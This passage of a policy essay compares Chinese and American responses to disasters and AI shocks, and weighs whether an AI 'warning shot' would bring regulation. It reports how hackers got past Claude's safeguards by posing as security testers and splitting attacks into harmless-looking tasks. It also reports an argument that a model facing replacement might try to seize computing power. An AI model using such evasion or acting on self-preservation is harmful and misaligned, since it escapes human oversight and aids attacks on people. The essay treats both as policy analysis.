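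Inspectors then found melamine in the products of 22 companies. The head of the national quality watchdog resigned, Sanlu's chairwoman received a life sentence, and the state executed two men who had made or sold the contaminated ingredients. Legislators passed the Food Safety Law in February 2009. They had been considering a draft since December 2007, before the scandal broke, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But in 2010 a court jailed Zhao Lianhai, whose son had fallen ill, for campaigning with other victims' parents.

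On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train near Wenzhou ran into another that had stopped after lightning damaged signalling equipment. Railway workers buried a wrecked carriage at the site, and millions of people posted angrily on the microblogging service Weibo. The State Council cut the top speed on the fastest lines from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, extending a slowdown the railway ministry had begun that spring for other reasons. In December an official inquiry reported that the signalling equipment was badly designed, and it held 54 officials responsible. The government abolished the ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways, in 2013, although its debts and corruption were also reasons. The high-speed network grew about sixfold in the decade after the crash without another collision on that scale.

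China's record on chemical safety is worse than its record on railways. In August 2015 a warehouse exploded at the port of Tianjin. Its owners, one of whom was the son of a former port police chief, had stored large quantities of hazardous chemicals closer to homes than the rules allowed. The CAC, the internet regulator, punished 50 websites for spreading rumors about the disaster, and courts convicted 49 people, about half of them officials. The government also ordered many chemical plants to move away from cities. In March 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province killed 78 people, and investigators again found illegal storage and negligent local officials. Railways may have been easier to make safe because a single ministry ran them, whereas thousands of companies handle dangerous chemicals and many have friends in local government.

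### Death quotas

China has tried to make local officials care about safety by tying their careers to it. In 2004 the central government began setting each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, including deaths in coal mines. Officials in a province that exceeded its ceiling risked being passed over for promotion.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared these ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported. The reported deaths bunched just below the ceilings, which suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers. If they had only worked to improve safety, about as many provinces should have ended the year just above the ceiling as just below it. Some provinces extended the policy to city officials under the slogan "no safety, no promotion". Reported deaths fell faster there, but Fisman and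 Wang attribute at least part of this to manipulation.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), an earlier study by the same authors, suggests that the targets did some good. It covers Chinese companies in dangerous industries, and counts a company as connected if a senior executive used to be a high-ranking official. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies, but the gap was smaller in provinces that tied officials' promotion to safety. Official coal-mine deaths also fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to 931 in 2014. Falsified figures are unlikely to explain a fall that large, especially as the government was closing thousands of small, dangerous mines at the time.

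China's central government can therefore make officials take a danger seriously if it can count the victims. The same pressure gives officials a reason to hide victims, and it does not make them act on dangers that have not yet killed anyone.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later, China's State Council suspended approvals of new reactors until it had revised the safety standards, and ordered checks on existing plants. In the same statement, it assured the public that every Chinese reactor was safe, according to China Daily's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011).

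Beijing had not reacted this way to Chernobyl in 1986, when it insisted that its nuclear policy would not change, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear power in China*. China had no working nuclear power plant then. By 2011 it had 13 reactors and was building more than two dozen more, about 40 percent of all those under construction in the world, according to IndustryWeek's *China Orders Inspections of Nuclear Plants*. Japan was also close enough to frighten people. A rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation started a rush on shops in Zhejiang province, and Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts later found that censors had deleted a large share of the posts about it. They concluded from millions of posts that censors cared more about stopping crowds from forming than about silencing criticism.

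The Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* calls China the only major nuclear state to suspend new approvals. Germany went further by closing old reactors, but it had no plans to build new ones. Chinese inspectors finished their checks by August 2011 and found no major breaches of the rules. The government could have resumed approvals then, but in February 2012 the State Council sent the inspection report and a draft safety plan back for more work.

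The State Council adopted a safety plan in October 2012, 19 months after the suspension. According to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*, the new terms allowed only a "small number" of approvals a year, only coastal sites, and only "Generation III" designs, which have better protection against severe accidents. This was a marked slowdown from 2009 and 2010, when construction started on nine and ten reactors respectively. The design rule also set back the CPR-1000, an older type derived from French reactors, of which companies had been planning more than 50.

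The government kept costs down by letting companies continue building the 25 reactors it had already approved and by adopting a design rule that suited its industrial policy. State-owned companies were already racing to develop their own Generation III reactors, which China could build at home and sell abroad. *The China Syndrome?* (King and Ramana, 2015) found that the government carried out various safety measures after 2011, but that safety did not always come first when these measures clashed with energy targets or the interests of nuclear companies and local governments.

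China gave up more by banning inland reactors, and that ban has lasted longer. Inland plants need river water for cooling, and an accident could contaminate it for millions of people downstream. Officials in Wangjiang county petitioned against a plant planned at Pengze, across the Yangtze. In 2015 Focus Taiwan reported that 31 inland sites had passed preliminary reviews and that a restart was in sight, but the restart did not happen. *China is building half of the world's new nuclear power* (Bernardi and Huang, 2024) lists 185 inland reactors as cancelled, with a combined capacity of 201 gigawatts, about twice that of all the reactors operating in the United States. This figure overstates the ban's effect because it includes any announced project that made no progress for four years, and companies would probably never have built many of them anyway.

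Fukushima is still the best evidence that an accident abroad can lead Beijing to hold back a technology it wants. But China had a cheap substitute in coal. Even in 2023, nuclear power supplied only 5 percent of the country's electricity, while coal supplied more than half. The accident also did not turn China's leaders against nuclear power in general. *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the State Council has approved at least ten reactors a year since 2022 and wants 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, roughly double the 2024 level.

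### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Some Chinese media praised him at first, but more than 100 Chinese scientists then condemned the experiment, as did scientists abroad. Within days the government ordered an investigation and told He's team to stop work.

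On 30 December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that his team had forged an ethics certificate, recruited eight couples and produced a third baby. Prosecutors had to charge all three defendants with practising medicine without a license, because no Chinese law dealt directly with editing embryos for reproduction. Ethical guidelines had forbidden it since 2003, but the penalties were mild and officials rarely enforced them.

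*Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"* (Wang, Shang and Zhang, 2022) describes the legislation that followed the babies' birth as "event-driven". The Civil Code of May 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to respect health, morality and the public interest. The Biosecurity Law, passed that October, classified biological research by risk and let officials ban offenders from the field for life. The paper says that legislators proposed this law in reaction to the babies, and that COVID-19 then sped it up. In December, an amendment to the criminal law made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to three years in prison for serious cases and up to seven for the worst.

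The rules still had gaps. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, reads the new offence as covering only people who practise medicine illegally, whereas Wang and colleagues think it applies to anyone, including qualified doctors. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, complained that the rules were scattered across many documents and that it was unclear which agency was in charge. They also wanted a higher authority than a hospital's own ethics committee to approve risky trials. The health ministry published draft rules on such trials in early 2019, but the government did not issue a final version until autumn 2025.

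Some of the response went beyond genetics. In October 2019 China set up a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, with separate subcommittees for the life sciences and AI. National guidelines on science ethics followed in March 2022. Peng and colleagues see a general shift from putting new technology first to putting precaution first, at least in biology.

The He Jiankui case resembles an AI scare in some ways. One small team did something experts had warned about, the victims were few, and the alarm was mostly about what might come next. The Chinese government also cared about its reputation abroad. But the ban was easy to impose, because no large Chinese industry wanted to sell edited babies, and the government still allows basic research on embryos. The government forbade one use of gene editing while continuing to support the technology. He Jiankui has gone back to research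 since his release in 2022. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he may not work on assisted reproduction or apply for research funds. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, reports that he opened a laboratory to study gene therapies for rare diseases.

### Does censorship cause "disaster amnesia"?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, think China's record on disasters makes an AI catastrophe more likely. They argue that the party hides accidents and falsifies death tolls to avoid criticism, so the public forgets and cannot demand reform. They also argue that companies take more risks when they expect little punishment, and that people become too optimistic about technology when they rarely hear about it going wrong. They cite an Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks,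 compared with 35 percent of Americans.

Drexel and Kelley add that a country trying to catch up tends to accept more danger than the leader does, and that frightened officials would make an AI accident worse by concealing it. They anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more than the United States does, but think those rules mainly protect the party and help Chinese companies compete. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said she expected little change because Chinese media draw no lessons from failed technologies and whistleblowers have almost no protection.

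There is fairly strong evidence that the public forgot He Jiankui's case. His trial was closed to the public, and the sociologist Joy Zhang told Times Higher Education that the case soon "disappeared" from public discussion (*China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’*). Peng and colleagues searched Chinese media and social networks for three phrases about gene-edited babies and found only 17,523 messages in the year from December 2020, in a country with about a billion internet users. Discussion peaked that December and then gradually faded.

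Yet the government changed the criminal law that same month. Officials may remember a disaster that the public has forgotten, but Drexel and Kelley tend not to distinguish the two. They write that the milk scandal and the Wenzhou crash had "limited impacts on public safety", which is hard to reconcile with the later record of the high-speed railways. They also do not discuss China's response to Fukushima. China was in a hurry to build reactors, but it suspended approvals when most of its competitors did not. Optimism about AI may also have causes other than censorship, since people whose incomes rose for decades alongside new technology have good reason to like it. That optimism was not fixed, at least among Chinese experts and officials. AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing by August 2024, as Sheehan (2024) reports in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, though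 concern about it remained tied to competition with other countries.

The argument is much stronger on concealment. Local or national officials hid SARS, the contaminated milk and the early spread of COVID-19, even though a law passed after SARS required honest reporting. Democracies have this problem too, as the manufacturer's silence about the near miss at Davis-Besse showed. But an American engineer or journalist who exposes a danger is less likely to go to prison and can more easily keep public attention on it.

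Fukushima and the gene-edited babies are the most encouraging Chinese cases, but neither depended on an official passing bad news upwards, because foreign television showed the explosions in Japan and He Jiankui announced his own experiment. They are good evidence that Chinese leaders can act quickly against a danger they know about, but very weak evidence of how soon those leaders would hear of an accident inside a Chinese AI company.

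## The first AI shocks, 2016–2025

Neither government had to deal with a major AI accident between 2016 and 2025. Four demonstrations of AI's abilities got their attention instead: AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players; ChatGPT; DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese competitor to ChatGPT; and a spying campaign in which AI did most of the work. Officials could not miss the first three, because the companies that built them wanted publicity.

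### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Two years earlier, experts had thought a computer would need another decade to reach this level. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 280 million people in China watched the match live. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese teenager who was then the world's top player.

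Two months later, China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularized the idea that the Ke Jie match was China's "Sputnik moment" and set off the rush to catch up with the United States. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan used the same phrase about AlphaGo. They spoke to the New York Times anonymously, and Quartz summarized their claim more cautiously, as being only that the Go defeats "played a role".

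The planning began before the Ke Jie match. In February 2017, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's "AI 2.0" proposal joined the list of national megaprojects, which brings substantial funding. Premier Li Keqiang included AI in his annual work report for the first time that March. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund in June.

The Lee Sedol match is a better candidate, but Chinese officials were already interested in AI. In July 2015 the State Council's "Internet Plus" guideline, a plan to spread the internet through the economy, called for investment in AI. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after Lee lost, but officials wrote it to carry out the 2015 guideline. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, an English translation, describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. The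 five-year plan released in the same month as the match also listed AI among the emerging industries to develop.

China made AI a higher priority after March 2016. Roberts and colleagues found that earlier documents treated it as one useful technology among many, whereas the 2017 plan was the first national strategy devoted to it. AlphaGo and American policy probably both contributed to the change. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* calls three AI reports published by the Obama administration in late 2016 a second trigger.

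Bureaucratic interest also mattered. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, argue that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, pushed the plan to stay relevant. The ministry already ran the research programs behind some of the technology, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. This fits Kingdon's theory well because AlphaGo gave people with a proposal a better argument for it.

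The plan helped raise China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, although private investors were already excited about AI and the plan covered only the last five months of 2017. The State Council also promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", in the words of DigiChina's *Full Translation*, and to write laws and ethical standards by 2025. But Sheehan thinks party leaders who used such phrases in those years mostly meant national security and Chinese control over the technology.

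The Chinese plan, partly prompted by an American-owned company's victory at Go in Seoul, then alarmed Washington and gave the United States a reason to move faster. In 2018 Congress created a commission on AI and national security, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission reported in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI.

### ChatGPT in the United States

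OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 initially made the American government more cautious. The leading companies were all American, so Washington could listen to warnings without worrying that it was already behind. Many of the warnings came from the people building the technology. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license such models.

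No laboratory paused, but in July President Joe Biden got seven companies to promise safety tests, and on 30 October he signed a long executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI, and that it had added to his concerns about the technology.

The order's strictest rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of such models to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results. The order did not let the government block a release, and the new AI Safety Institute depended on companies volunteering their models for testing.

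Biden was also trying to slow China's progress in AI. His administration had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it tightened the restrictions two weeks before he signed the order. American officials evidently saw no contradiction between worrying about AI and wanting to stay ahead in it.

Congress passed no comparable law, and the most serious attempt at binding rules came from California. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously favored the amended version. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed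 it on 29 September.

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid could be more dangerous. He also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but the lack of one made the bill easier to veto. Supporters had most of the legislature behind them, but they could not name anyone whom a frontier model had seriously hurt in the way the bill was meant to prevent. A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement.

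Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal government's main response to ChatGPT, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months. This was a result of the election rather than of any development in the technology. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation.

### ChatGPT in China

When ChatGPT came out, the United States had just restricted chip exports to China, China's economy was weak, and people in several Chinese cities were protesting against the government's COVID-19 lockdowns. The softer AI rules that followed therefore can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

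On 28 April 2023, China's Politburo called for the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, and told officials to prevent its risks. On 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission, which called for better control over the security of data and AI. The leaders did not explain at either meeting what the party would do if developing AI conflicted with controlling its risks.

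In July 2023, Chinese regulators issued rules on generative AI that dropped the April draft's impossible standard for training data and exempted models that companies build but do not offer to the public. The exemption suggests that regulators were mainly trying to control what people read. It would make much less sense if they were trying to prevent loss of control, since a powerful model could escape from a company's servers before anyone released it.

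Regulators also became more relaxed about chatbots as they got used to them. The Carnegie Endowment reports that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. It suggests officials may have realized that chatbots are less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

ChatGPT, however, led senior Chinese scientists to raise concerns about extreme risks more often and more urgently. Sheehan traces these concerns back to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took precautions. That September, an expert committee of the science ministry declared that AI should always remain under human control. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's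 release, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the government's advisory committees and company executives say little in public. China's leaders soon adopted some of the academics' language. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, repeated the demand that AI stay under human control. Two weeks later, a Chinese vice minister of science went to Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, as did the United States and the European Union.

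Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration partly because it did not require China to do anything and partly because they feared that other countries would write the rules without them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, China sent mostly diplomats rather than technical experts.

The Third Plenum, a party meeting held in July 2024, is better evidence because its audience was Chinese. Its decision calls for AI safety oversight in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that by "safety" the party meant protection from large-scale accidents or disasters, not censorship. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable. However, the official explanation of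 the decision listed jobs, privacy and international relations among AI's risks and did not mention frontier models.

ChatGPT therefore pushed regulators in China to loosen rules within months, and after about 20 months it helped scientists get a vague sentence about safety into a party document.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed about as well as the best American models, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said that one training run for an earlier model had cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company.

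Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, meaning that it risked losing to China. In February, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute.

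The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It contained more than 90 proposals, mostly to build data centres faster, cut regulations and export more American AI. The plan was cautious in places, with measures to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to fund research on how AI systems reach their decisions. Officials were also to check Chinese models for propaganda.

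It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSeek caused. Trump had promised to deregulate AI before the company became widely known, and as with AlphaGo in China, a rival's success mainly helped people who already wanted to develop AI faster. DeepSeek's success also left some policy disputes unsettled. The US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. Technology companies and the White House had wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it that same month.

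The same model gave leaders in Beijing confidence. In February Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Hospitals, hotels and local governments rushed to use the company's models, often to show loyalty to the party's "AI Plus" campaign to put AI into every industry. But in the first quarter of 2025, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier, so state-owned companies and indebted local governments paid for much of the expansion.

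### The theory of four policy eras

DeepSeek also tests the theory that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels weak. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | How leaders saw China's position in AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
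| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020, then 8.4 percent | Large fines and strict rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment above 21 percent in mid-2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, delay to a general AI law |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | At or near the frontier | Weak | Faster adoption, labels on AI content, more control over DeepSeek |

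The mechanism is plausible because strict rules slow growth and research, and leaders will accept that more willingly when they think their industry is strong enough to withstand it. In the Crackdown era, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so officials had some reason to think that strict rules would not hold the industry back. When ChatGPT showed that they had misjudged China's position, they changed course within months.

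But the crackdown went far beyond AI. In the same period, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and eliminated most of the private tutoring industry. Confidence in China's facial recognition software cannot explain the action against tutoring companies. Xi was reasserting the party's authority over private business in general, and AI companies may have been targeted only as part of that effort.

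"Control" in this theory mostly means control over information and companies, which is a bigger problem for predicting the effect of an AI scare. Official interest in catastrophic risks instead grew steadily from 2021 to 2024, first while Beijing felt strong and then while it felt behind. The Bletchley Declaration and the Third Plenum's call for oversight both came during the Catch-Up era, when the theory would predict less regulation. Scientists' warnings and foreign summits seem to explain them better. If so, Beijing could loosen censorship of chatbots and still become more worried about loss of control, or do the reverse.

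The early evidence since DeepSeek is mixed. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require companies to label AI-generated content, as the theory would predict. But in August the State Council had set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of users by 2027, which seems at odds with an imminent clampdown.

### China's preparations in 2025

Beijing began to prepare for AI accidents in 2025, although China had not had a serious one. In February it revised its National Emergency Response Plan, first issued in 2006 after SARS, and listed AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Chinese ministries and local governments write their own emergency plans to match the national one, so an official who wants to prepare for a runaway AI agent can now cite the national plan as grounds for doing so.

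At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi warned that AI posed unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor it, give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies. He also spent much of the session on making China self-sufficient in advanced chips and software. CnAISDA, a network of AI safety researchers, was founded the same year.

The most detailed evidence of what Chinese officials worry about is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the CAC, one that writes technical standards and one that responds to computer emergencies, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it. The first version had already mentioned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe what the second version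 added:

- **Open-weight models.** Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss their risks. A flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can train their own malicious versions.
- **Weapons.** The drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.
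- **Loss of control.** A new appendix put human control first among its principles, and the drafters proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.
- **Work.** The first version had mentioned jobs only vaguely. The second warned that demand for traditional labor could fall sharply.

The drafters also proposed grading AI systems by their intelligence, their purpose and how widely they are used. Ten days after publication, the standards body invited organizations to help turn this idea into a formal standard.

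The framework is not binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks without ranking them. Its remedy for open-weight models is especially weak, recommending only that developers better assess how flaws spread. A serious remedy might require Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models for free. The government had mostly encouraged these releases, and nobody had yet asked the party to give up anything it wanted.

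Still, these documents can turn into rules quickly. Four months after version 1.0, the same standards body published a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards were in force within a year of version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer therefore think that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese officials and companies, despite its English translation. They attribute the changes in version 2.0 to new technology, such as open-source models and models that reason step by step, and do not mention any accident. In October 2025, China's legislature added a general clause on AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law. A third version of the framework followed in 2026.

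### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had discovered the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored it.

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. They told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing its clients' defences, then divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. A few of the attacks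 succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and claiming to have found secrets that were already public.

Some security researchers questioned how new the campaign was, and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others would need to check its account. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless the country immediately made regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied by accusing Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that would hurt open-source competitors.

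Few other politicians drew that conclusion. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the attack, but Congress passed no limits on AI models. Several features of the attack made it look like a problem of rivalry with China. The hackers appeared to work for a foreign government and controlled the AI throughout, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. Anthropic did not name the victims, and the public noticed no harm. The obvious remedies were to keep China away from American models and to build better defences. Anthropic itself argued that defenders needed AI as capable as the attackers', which most American officials took as a reason to build more powerful models.

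Beijing had no reason to treat the report as a warning either. Acknowledging the danger it showed would have meant discussing who sent the hackers, and China routinely denies sponsoring any.

The Trump administration relaxed even its rivalry with China when that rivalry cost money. On 8 December, less than four weeks after the report, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which were much more powerful than the H20, as long as the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Three days later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries.

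## What analysts predicted an AI scare would do

Anthropic's report on the 2025 spying campaign changed little in Washington or Beijing, but the public had seen no harm from the attacks. People who study AI risk had argued for years about whether a worse event would change more. They usually call such an event a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster or frightening near miss that comes before a much bigger disaster. Many assumed that governments would not act until there was a warning shot.

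### The hopeful view

Optimists predict that AI will fail visibly before it becomes too powerful to stop, and that the failure will make restraint politically possible. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before the summer of 2026, argues for both predictions.

Early writers on AI risk mostly expected no visible failure, because they imagined a system that would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. The essay counters that companies now retrain and replace their models frequently. A model that expected to be replaced soon would have less reason to wait, and might try to seize computing power while it was still too weak to succeed. Today's models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail in public.

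The political argument is that governments are better at reacting than at anticipating. Before an accident, someone who wants AI regulated has to ask officials to "act now based on a potential future scenario". Afterwards, they can make the much more familiar request to fix something that has already gone wrong. Officials might then seriously consider pauses in development, limits on releasing models and compulsory oversight. The essay cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

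This is Kingdon's policy window applied to AI. The author has only moderate confidence in the argument and thinks the response to an incident could be good or bad. The author therefore advises people to decide in advance what they would do after each kind of incident, so that panic and self-interest don't distort their judgment.

Some evidence suggests that even a terrible accident would change minds less than optimists hope. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI's dangers and asked what would change their estimates. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent. They would have raised this to 1 percent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25 percent after escalating accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of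 damage. Perhaps the second figure is low because they expected a strong public reaction to such accidents and trusted governments to make AI safer in response, rather than because they were unwilling to change their minds.

### Which disasters would lead to restraint

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have tried to work out which disasters could bring one about. They were writing in or after July 2026, so they had a little hindsight. They listed eight conditions:

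- The event is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- People feel its effects or can picture them vividly.
- It is sudden, so that people do not get used to it gradually.
- It surprises people who thought AI was safe.
- People blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It makes them hostile to further AI development rather than eager for more.
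- Somebody has a workable policy ready, and well-placed people support it.

The researchers rated five kinds of event against seven of the eight conditions. They left out the last condition because it depends more on campaigners and officials than on the event.

| Event | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | Sudden, deadly and frightening | AI's role may be impossible to prove, and AI would help to fight the disease |
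| AI in military command | Officers see its power for themselves | Adoption is secret and gradual, with no obvious cost to the user |
| Armed robots used against people | Shocking footage | People get used to each step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| Much better software for drones | Could surprise defence officials | Every military would want it |
| An AI cyberattack on essential services | Disrupts daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | People expect such attacks, and defenders will ask for more AI |

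The researchers doubt that a pandemic, many people's first idea of a wake-up event, would lead to limits on AI. Showing that a chatbot had helped somebody design a virus would be even harder than tracing the origin of COVID-19. An AI company might find the conversation in its records, but it might have deleted the records or prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker could split the work between several accounts, or use an open-weight model, which would leave no records for a company to search. Meanwhile, governments would be using AI to develop vaccines and could easily conclude that they needed more of it. A severe pandemic might also leave them too busy to regulate AI while companies continued to improve it.

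An attack on essential services would be easier to trace to AI. When hackers used AI agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the code changed too quickly for human programmers to have written it. The researchers think that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved, although the hackers had done no physical damage. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it.

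Even so, the researchers expect most of the anger after an AI cyberattack to go elsewhere. If a foreign government ordered the attack, the public would blame that government. Security companies would say that only better AI could stop the next attack. The researchers think this argument might eventually fail if attacks continued and the promised defences did not work.

The analysts are more pessimistic about military uses, because armies are adopting AI gradually and like the results. The American military's Maven system, in development since 2017, has an estimated 80,000 users. Image recognition sped up its targeting tenfold, and language models sped it up another fivefold. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and its General Staff says that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent. A country that sees robots saving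 soldiers' lives will probably want more robots.

The researchers conclude that there may never be an incident that produces an adequate response. But they want a halt to frontier AI, so a law that only required safety tests would be inadequate by their standard. Not every condition on the list can be necessary, because the ozone hole led to restraint although it was neither sudden nor visible to the public. The list also barely covers loss of control, because the researchers left the study of AI systems that escape or act on their own to future work.

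### Why a scare might be wasted

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, 75 percent of students who were alone responded, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

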